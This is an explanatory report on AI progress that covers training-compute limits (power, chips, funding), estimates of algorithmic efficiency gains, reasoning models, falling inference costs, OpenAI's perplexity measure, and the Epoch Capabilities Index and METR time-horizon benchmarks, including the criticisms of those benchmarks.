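| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
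| Steps that must happen one after another | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, was likely to be feasible by 2030. Training compute would reach that level if it grew 4-fold a year. Grok 4 was ahead of that path in 2025, so growth from Grok 4 would need to be only about 3.3-fold a year to reach the same level by 2030.

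Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit reached. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took 16,000 H100 chips and 27 megawatts. The 2030 training run would use 5,000 times as much computing. Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as energy-efficient, shorter number formats to double that efficiency, and runs to last 3 times as long, which together would cut the power needed by a factor of 24. The run would then draw about 200 times as much power as Llama's did, or roughly 6 gigawatts. A later study by Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI gives a range of 4 to 16 gigawatts.

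The largest data centre in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and the biggest sites draw close to one gigawatt. A 6-gigawatt training run would need a far bigger site or several linked ones. Construction has been quick so far. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computing power of leading systems had doubled every nine months, and Epoch AI's data show that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. This is a rare case where growth may have sped up, though the two studies measure different things and the newer one covers only about two years. A gigawatt site now takes about two years to build. In 2025 Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but it now expects the site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

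AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips, and advanced packaging, which joins those stacks to the processor. The 2024 study predicted that these two would limit production, while silicon wafers would be plentiful. Epoch AI later confirmed that memory and packaging were the bottlenecks in 2025. Memory makers had increased their output of high-bandwidth memory partly by using capacity taken from ordinary memory, and they can take only a limited amount.

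Even so, chip supply is on course to reach the projected requirement well before 2030. Epoch AI calculated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take almost 20 million H100-equivalents, and that the world would need about 100 million if one company could get a fifth of them. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, and at the recent pace that total would grow fivefold in less than two years.

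### Time and money

Until now, developers have also gained computation by training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. Without this, training compute would have grown about 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold. *Slowdown After 2028*, another forum post, gets almost the same figure, 3.55-fold a year, by comparing the chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with those planned for a single site in 2026.

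Very long runs are wasteful, because a company that starts later can use better chips and methods. Suppose a model has to be ready on a fixed date, and that chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g. A run of T years has to start T years earlier, with worse technology, so what it achieves is proportional to:

T × e^(−gT)

This is greatest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that methods improve 3-fold a year and chips 1.35-fold, so g is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or about 1.4. The best run length is therefore 1/1.4 years, or about 8.6 months. If the trend continues, runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% range of August 2025 to September 2029. After that, developers will need more chips to keep up the same growth.

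Frontier training runs can take computing capacity from other uses for a while. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, estimates that a frontier run occupies about 2.5% of the world's AI capacity while it lasts. If training compute grows 5-fold a year, world capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, and runs stay the same length, that share doubles every year, reaching 20% after three years and 100% after a little more than five.

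The size of the market will also limit how fast individual companies can grow. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this into a 17-fold rise in computing power, to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. By then, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic together probably had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI capacity. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their computing every year while the world tripled its own, they would hold about 80% within five years, and could then grow hardly any faster than the chip industry.

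Keeping up 4-fold growth would then require the whole industry to more than double its spending every year, from about $1 trillion in 2027 to roughly $7 trillion in 2029 at the current rate of chip improvement. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. Funding is already getting tighter. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Funding now looks more likely than power or chips to be the first limit on growth.

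Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) describes how growth might slow. Investors prefer to expand in steps and see what each step earns before paying for the next, but bigger steps take longer. A company can rent $30 million of computing almost at once, while a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build and a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. A company that had $15 billion of computing in 2025 and grew 2.2-fold a year would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but these delays would push that back to around 2035.

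So far the leading companies have exceeded this forecast. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The longest delays, for new chip factories, apply only at about $300 billion, which neither company has reached.

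### What slower growth would do to AI progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much AI progress would slow if growth in computing slowed. They measure ability by the time horizon, a scale from the research group METR. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the system is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

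In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the methods. Methods improve through experiments, which also use computing. If training and experiments grow in step, the result is:

growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + δ) × growth rate of computing

Here γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute with the same methods, and δ is the percentage gain in methods that 1% more research input eventually brings. The paper's estimates are about 0.45 for γ and 0.95 for δ. At those values, a training run ten times larger would make the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. If research input also grew tenfold, the resulting better methods would eventually raise that to nearly 8 times. Because γ and δ are constants, halving the growth rate of computing halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so a doubling time of seven months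 becomes fourteen.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the methods are nearly the same and only the computation differs. On logarithmic scales, the points lay close to straight lines with similar slopes, though the lines flattened slightly at the top. A single slope explained 91% of the variation.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI systems would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. If the required success rate is 80% instead of 50%, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. When they let γ decline, as the flattening suggests it might, the delay to a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

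The model includes compute for experiments as well as final training runs, so GPT-5 does not necessarily contradict it by being better than GPT-4.5 with less training compute. OpenAI's total spending on computing for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

A more serious objection is that methods also depend on people. But when Whitfill and colleagues added research staff to the model and let staff numbers keep growing, halving the growth of computing still cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45%. Their forecast assumes that AI systems can't speed up research enough to make up for scarce computing. If AI can, progress could continue or even accelerate while the supply of chips grows more slowly.

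## How much do better methods add to raw computing power?

Developers also improve AI by using computation more efficiently. A common estimate is that better methods cut the training compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year, though published estimates range from 1.6 to 60. Much of the gain may come from a few inventions that help mainly in very large training runs. If so, progress in methods depends partly on growth in computing power and would slow if that growth slowed.

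### Measuring the saving

To measure algorithmic progress, researchers fix a level of performance and calculate how much less computation each year's methods need to reach it. If the methods of 2022 need 900 units of computation to reach some score and those of 2024 need 100, the requirement has fallen ninefold in two years, or threefold a year. This measure includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms, so Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) uses the term "software progress" instead.

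Effective compute combines this saving with the computation that developers actually use:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain from better methods

If training compute grows 5-fold a year and methods become 3 times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, doubling about every three months. After two years, a developer would have 25 times the computation and methods 9 times as efficient, enough to train a model that would have needed 225 times the original computation with the old methods. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2-fold to 6-fold a year for methods, which would put yearly growth in effective compute between 10-fold and 30-fold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses slower growth in hardware and investment, multiplies 1.5 by 2.5 by 3, and rounds the result down to 10-fold a year.

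All these sums assume that a better method saves the same proportion of computation in a small training run as in a huge one.

### The first estimates

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI retrained well-known image-recognition systems to see how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, a system from 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu later fitted a statistical model to image-recognition results and got a halving every 9 months. Their 95% range, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives as 4 to 25 months, includes the earlier estimate of 16 months.

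Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did the same for text. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of Wikipedia articles and other prose, where the test is how well a model predicts the next token. They started from a known formula for the prediction error:

prediction error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of weights in the model, D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that no model could remove. The other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that each year of progress multiplies N and D by fixed factors, as if a newer model had more weights and more training text than it did. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the product of the two factors is the yearly gain in effective compute.

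By this method, the computation needed to reach a given prediction error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over the ten years from 2014 to 2023, better methods gave an estimated gain of about 22,000-fold, while the computation used in training runs grew about a million-fold. On these estimates, raw computing power contributed more than better methods did. The uncertainty is enormous over ten years, because the slow end of the range implies a gain of about 340-fold and the fast end about 100 million-fold. No pair of models in the paper's data shows a saving anywhere near 22,000-fold.

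They tested for acceleration by comparing the doubling time before and after each year from 2016 to 2020. They estimated somewhat faster progress after every cutoff, but the difference was large only for 2017, and they found no strong evidence of a drastic speedup. The test used so few models that it could easily have missed a moderate speedup.

A more serious problem is the assumption that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could distort the result badly, and Anson Ho accepts in Epoch AI's 2026 article that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than his paper estimated. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson let efficiency vary between developers in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026). Using 809 models and a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, they found that some developers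 got up to 61 times as much out of their computation as others. Even within one company, models could differ more than 40-fold in efficiency. Progress shared by the whole field still raised efficiency 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year.

Mertens and colleagues also found that training compute explained 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models. Methods mattered much more for small models. The minimum compute that major developers needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold over the period.

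### Inventions that pay off at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify by experiment the inventions behind an estimated 22,000-fold gain in the efficiency of language models. They took a small transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models, and replaced one component at a time with an older version. Most of the improvements each saved less than half of the computation. All of them together, including the transformer itself, gave a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM, the type of network that came before. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding other researchers' estimates for innovations the team had not tested still left the total under 100-fold.

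They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. At a modest level of accuracy it needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation, and at a higher one about a twenty-ninth. Extending the trend to typical training runs of 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold, made up of:

| Source of the gain | Saving at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
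| Switching from LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold |
| Training on more text for a given size of network | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold |

The second row is the change from the "Kaplan" rule of 2020, which put most additional computation into bigger networks, to the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022, which increases the size of the network and the amount of text in equal proportion. The first two gains are larger in bigger training runs, and together they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. In a very small training run, the whole decade's progress might be only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over ten years.

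Developers adopted the transformer once, but it saved a larger proportion of computation every year because training runs kept growing. Steady exponential gains in efficiency therefore may not reflect a stream of new inventions. Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured rate also depends on the model used for comparison. A series of ever-larger modern transformers appears to gain 63% in efficiency each year when compared with an LSTM, but has a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer. Forecasts that multiply a compute trend by an algorithmic trend are therefore unreliable, because slower growth in computing would reduce both.

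The experiments were tiny, however. The largest network had 29 million weights, and the LSTM results had to be extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the year to February 2026 with little growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by inventions that depend on scale.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the effects of better training text and better recipes for building models. They took a published recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on the different combinations. Over the six years, newer text reduced the computing power needed 12-fold, and newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Together, the newest recipe and text improved on the oldest pair by only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. Patel and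 Han suggest that small models benefit unusually from carefully filtered text, and that many improvements to recipes mattered because they stopped very large training runs from failing, a benefit that an experiment on small models can't detect.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Epoch AI's best guess in February 2026 was that methods improve about 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. This estimate includes post-training, which the older studies mostly leave out. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, gives the highest figure. MIRI tracked the least computation any model had used so far to reach each level of ability, and estimated that this minimum halves every two months.

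| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known inventions, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | Knowledge and reasoning, 2023–2024 | About 3.5-fold |
| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10-fold |
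| MIRI | Catching up with a level already reached | 60-fold |

Catching up is easier than advancing because developers can use distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. The saving looks very large because the usual accounting leaves out the teacher's training compute, and distillation doesn't by itself produce a model better than the teacher. Comparisons over short periods are also unreliable. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar scores and a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that one comparison would imply a more than 200-million-fold gain in training efficiency.

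The higher figures in the table are mostly newer, but they also measure different things, so the table gives little support to any claim that algorithmic progress has sped up.

### Training models to reason

In 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it replies. OpenAI trained it partly with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens the kinds of reasoning that lead to correct answers.

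Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates how much extra pre-training would have matched the gains from reasoning training. It fits a curve relating pre-training compute to scores for OpenAI's ordinary models, then finds the point that matches o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, o1 performed as if its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, had received about 9 times as much pre-training. The actual extra training was probably less than 20%. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude models was similar, at around 10 times, with a range from no gain to 100 times. Comparing Claude models with long reasoning switched on and off suggested that training and longer thinking each contributed about a threefold gain.

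The gain was large in mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and close to zero on about a tenth of the benchmarks, such as one on working out where a photograph was taken.

Measures based on text prediction miss nearly all of this, because the model has to predict each token without reasoning first. By such a measure, o1 might look no better than GPT-4o. Developers also rarely publish how much computation they use for post-training, so nobody can reliably estimate its trend.

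Turning on longer thinking made Claude's answers 10 to 20 times as long, and so more expensive. Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by letting models make good use of longer outputs, so users pay for the improvement every time they run the model. From OpenAI's published charts for o1, he estimates that matching the benefit of 100 times more thinking would have taken 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that these charts have too few points to support a firm conclusion, and that the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance falls quickly.

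### The falling price of a given ability

On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to solve the same share. Each token cost more, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance generally falls very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

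*The Price of Progress* (2025), which draws on a large set of past prices, also finds that prices fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year across tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Cheaper chips and competition between sellers account for some of this. To isolate the effect of better methods, the paper looks only at models that anyone can download and run, and removes the fall in hardware prices, which leaves a fall of about 3-fold a year. This is close to the estimates for training, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* calls the match a coincidence, since those estimates concern the cost of making a model rather than the cost of running it.

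Other figures are higher. Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends* found that the price of matching GPT-4 on graduate-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, with rates from 9-fold to 900-fold for other performance levels and tests. Epoch AI later called this poor evidence because it ignores the longer outputs of reasoning models. In September 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI reported a 13-fold fall over a year. These studies use different methods, so comparing them can't show whether the fall is speeding up. The best AI isn't necessarily getting cheaper to use, because the newest models often cost more per task than the ones they replace.

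### OpenAI's record of prediction error

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the prediction error of the company's base models (models before post-training). OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports this error as log-perplexity, the average of −ln(p) over all the tokens in a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. Hindustan Times reports that the test text is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, which OpenAI keeps out of the training data.

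Taking e to the power of minus the score gives the typical probability that the model assigned to the correct token:

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began solving major open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

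The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the perplexity score, where lower is better, changed little between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, then dropped sharply from GPT-5.3 onward. OpenAI describes "a steep acceleration in 2026", which it attributes mostly to long-term investment in research and computing, and to a lesser extent to automation.

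It is unclear whether this is a lasting acceleration or the end of a pause. The score fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and by 0.15 over the following three and a half years, so the average pace since GPT-4 is unremarkable. The pause may be partly an artefact, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some improvement. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a product of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this. Reasoning models also made their largest gains during the years when the score was flat, so the flat score doesn't mean that AI stopped improving.

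Pachocki proposed the measure because benchmarks go out of date, whereas researchers have tracked prediction error since before GPT-2. He also expects AI systems to start finding better pre-training methods themselves, possibly in 2027, and wants to be able to detect a sudden jump. He suggests that developers agree on a level of perplexity that none of them will go below until they can monitor their models better.

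Such a limit needs scores that are comparable across companies. Microsoft was able to publish one, 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, only because it had access to OpenAI's test text and divides text into tokens in the same way. Some code is impossible to predict, so the lowest possible score is above zero, but nobody knows what it is. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed a quarter of the avoidable error if the lowest possible score were 0.3, and nearly half if it were 0.6.

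## How can machine intelligence be put on a scale that holds over years?

No single test can track machine intelligence for a decade, because the best models soon score too high on it for the results to be informative. To get around this, Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, while METR grades tasks by how long they take people. Both methods rank models sensibly over several years, but they are weaker evidence on whether progress is accelerating, because the answer can depend on the units.

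### Why tests wear out

A new benchmark is usually so hard that all current models score near zero. For a while it separates good models from bad ones. Then the best models all score near the top, and the benchmark is saturated. Epoch AI puts the usual time to saturation at one to three years. Its records for three mathematics tests show the pattern:

| Model | School word problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (OTIS Mock AIME) | Very hard problems (FrontierMath) |
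|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (February 2023) | 11% | | |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | | 7% | 1% |
| o3 (April 2025) | | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | | 91% | 27% |

GSM8K left almost no room for progress after GPT-4, while FrontierMath showed hardly any progress before late 2024. A benchmark's useful range is also often narrower than 0% to 100%. Guessing gets 25% on a test with four options per question, and mistakes in the answer key can keep a perfect model below 100%.

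### Joining many tests into one index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a version of item response theory, a method from educational testing that can compare people who sat different exams. Its basic formula gives the chance that a person answers a question correctly:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty, both on the same scale. The number a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates people of similar ability. If θ and b are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. With a = 1, a person one unit above the question's difficulty has a 73% chance, a person two units above has 88%, and a person one unit below has 27%. With a = 2, a person one unit above has an 88% chance.

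Epoch AI treats each benchmark as a single question and uses the model's percentage score as the probability. A benchmark whose problems are all about equally hard has high discrimination, because models go from failing most of them to solving most of them over a small range of ability.

Models that have taken more than one test link the tests together. Suppose two tests both have a = 1, and model A scores 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. Model A is two units above the easy test and one unit below the hard test, so the hard test is three units harder. Model B has taken only the hard test and scored 73%, which puts it one unit above that test and two units above model A. Model B is therefore four units above the easy test, where the formula predicts it would score 98%.

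Real scores never fit together perfectly, so a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fit them all. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, and left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

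The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would change no prediction. Doubling them all and halving every discrimination would change none either, so someone has to choose the zero and the size of the unit. Ho, Denain and colleagues set both using one benchmark, WinoGrande, and on the resulting scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI sets the ECI's scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, an ECI of 150 doesn't mean 15% more ability than an ECI of 130, just as 30°C isn't 50% hotter than 20°C.

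A model's score can change when Epoch AI refits the index, even though the model has not changed. A new benchmark has few good results at first, which tends to make it look harder than it is. When better models are tested on it, the estimate of its difficulty changes, and so do the scores of every model tested earlier. Scores also depend on the two models used to fix the scale. The Rosetta Stone paper's estimate for OpenAI's o3 is about 146 or 147 when converted to ECI units. In a 2025 version of the ECI, which Epoch AI fitted to a somewhat different set of scores, o3 is at 144. A difference of two or three points between models is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

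A single number also hides differences in what models are good at. Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and lower on one that involves images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

### Grading tasks by human time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which is based on how long tasks take people. METR has about 230 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from single steps that take about a second to projects of up to 30 hours. It pays skilled professionals to do them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take.

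An AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

This is the same curve as in the ECI, with the logarithm of the human time t as the difficulty and the logarithm of h as the ability. METR measures the difficulty of each task by timing people, whereas Epoch AI infers the difficulty of each benchmark from the scores of AI models. The slope β shows how quickly the system's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

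When t equals h, the predicted success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. Setting the success rate to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is a good example. METR's *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), by Alexander Barry, gives it a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, and the note's other figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Together these mean that β is about 0.6, which gives the rest of the curve:

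| Time the task takes a human expert | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

Tasks must be a tenth as long for the failure rate to fall from 50% to 20%, so a headline that gives only the 50% horizon leaves out a lot.

The 50% figure also depends on how METR fits the curve. Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is strictly better than its real performance. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. This happened because METR fits one slope to tasks of every length, so a few surprising failures on easy tasks flatten the whole curve and raise the estimated success rate on long tasks. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35% and raised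 the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

The choice of tasks matters even more. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 of the original tasks took between one and four hours, the range in which the best models improved during 2025. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. In May 2026 METR warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. This is a limit of the test, since METR's June 2026 progress report describes AI agents that recreated complex programs without seeing the source code, work that would take people weeks.

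### What a time horizon does not mean

The hours in a 12-hour time horizon measure how long tasks take people, not how long an AI system can work alone. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

A model's chance of success also varies widely among tasks of similar length, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't imply an even chance on every 12-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them at the same time.

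Horizons in other kinds of work can be very different. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model uses a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

An employer also can't hand over every job shorter than the horizon, because some work is worth automating only if the success rate is 98% or more. METR can't measure horizons at that level. To measure a 99% horizon, it would need about 300 very varied tasks of each length, with far fewer than 1% of them containing errors.

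Finally, a longer time horizon doesn't necessarily make work cheaper. Ord points out that if the cost of running the best systems grows faster than their time horizons, they become less competitive with people even as those horizons lengthen. Part of the trend would then reflect higher spending per task.

### Witkin's criticisms and METR's answers

Nathan Witkin thinks the time horizon is too flawed to show much. His *Against the METR graph* focuses on how realistic the tasks are, whether AI models have already seen the answers, and how METR timed the people.

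Witkin questions how realistic the tasks are, quoting METR's own list of differences from ordinary work. A computer can grade every task, nobody else is involved, single mistakes rarely have serious consequences, and little changes while the agent works. METR also scored its tasks for "messiness", meaning how much they resemble difficult real work. No model in the original study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result.

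METR accepts most of this, and some of its later work supports Witkin. METR's *Notes* report that software project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. Kwa adds that companies can use any automatically graded task for training, so it's hard to build tasks that don't overstate performance in real work.

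Witkin also worries that models have memorised answers. About a third of HCAST, the collection that supplied most of METR's original tasks, has public solutions. METR has since tested for memorisation by leaving out all the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the current set. Most 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and nearly all of the drop came from a handful of AI research tasks, a kind that Opus 4.6 does unusually well. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the general trend, although Opus 4.6's result shows that a few tasks can greatly change a model's measured horizon.

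His strongest criticism is about the human timings. METR used 286 successful attempts to time 97 HCAST tasks, about three per task, and recruited participants mainly through its employees' professional contacts. It also paid them by the hour, so people who worked slowly earned more.

The sample is small, and Barry estimates that a fifth of individual timings are off by more than a factor of three from the true length. The pay argument is weaker, because there were bonuses for success and for being the fastest. If the rate is $80 an hour and a task takes two hours on average, then under the bonus rules Witkin describes, someone who finishes first in 90 minutes gets $360, while someone who takes four hours gets $400. That is $240 an hour compared with $100, so anyone with other work to do has a good reason to hurry.

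Kwa's note doesn't mention Witkin, but it addresses many of the same points. Kwa accepts that top engineers would be faster than the people METR timed, and that different conventions for setting the human times could change the time horizon by more than 25%. Kwa's main defence is that METR wanted to measure the rate of improvement rather than the exact horizon of any one model. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. The longest tasks are also about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so moderate errors have little effect on the slope of the trend.

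This defends the long-run trend well, but it is much less helpful for detecting acceleration. METR has no human timings for most of its longest tasks and relies on estimates. If those estimates are too high, they inflate the horizons of only the newest models, and the trend line bends upward even if progress was steady. Kwa credits this point to his colleague Tom Cunningham and accepts that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. Witkin's criticisms therefore weaken claims about recent acceleration and about what AI can do in an ordinary job much more than they weaken the finding that task length has grown exponentially for years.

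### Do these scales have natural units?

Even perfect data would leave a deeper problem. As with Elo ratings in chess, the choice of scale can change the shape of the growth. Suppose four models, released a year apart, answer 96%, 97%, 98% and 99% of questions correctly:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 96% | 97% | 98% | 99% | One point a year |
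| Questions per mistake | 25 | 33 | 50 | 100 | 33%, then 50%, then 100% |

On the first scale progress is steady, and on the second it accelerates, although both rows describe the same answers to the same questions.

The ECI and the time horizon are related in a similar way. Ho, Denain and colleagues compared their ability scores with METR's results and found a close fit to this formula, where C is the ability score and the horizon is in minutes:

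time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

Each gain of four or five points on the ECI goes with a doubling of the time horizon, so a straight line on an ECI chart corresponds to an exponential curve in hours. The two charts show nearly the same data in different units, even though progress looks steady on one and explosive on the other.

Gregory Lewis makes the fullest case against both scales in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis* (2026). He argues that any claim about the speed of progress needs a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement. On the ECI, a rise in score from 27% to 88% counts as three units only because Epoch AI chose the curve σ and assumed that every benchmark follows the same shape. Lewis points out that a model made of straight lines fits the data about equally well, so the data can't show which is right. He admits that this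 particular choice makes little difference to the broad trend.

Lewis worries more that people design new benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. Many of the benchmarks added since 2024 test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models, and on average they have about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones. Progress could then seem to speed up because the tests had shifted towards what the newest models do best. Lewis thinks METR's results may have the same flaw, since its short and long tasks come from different collections. In that case the two measures would not be independent evidence of acceleration. He calls his analysis far from conclusive, because the pattern also fits a real speedup.

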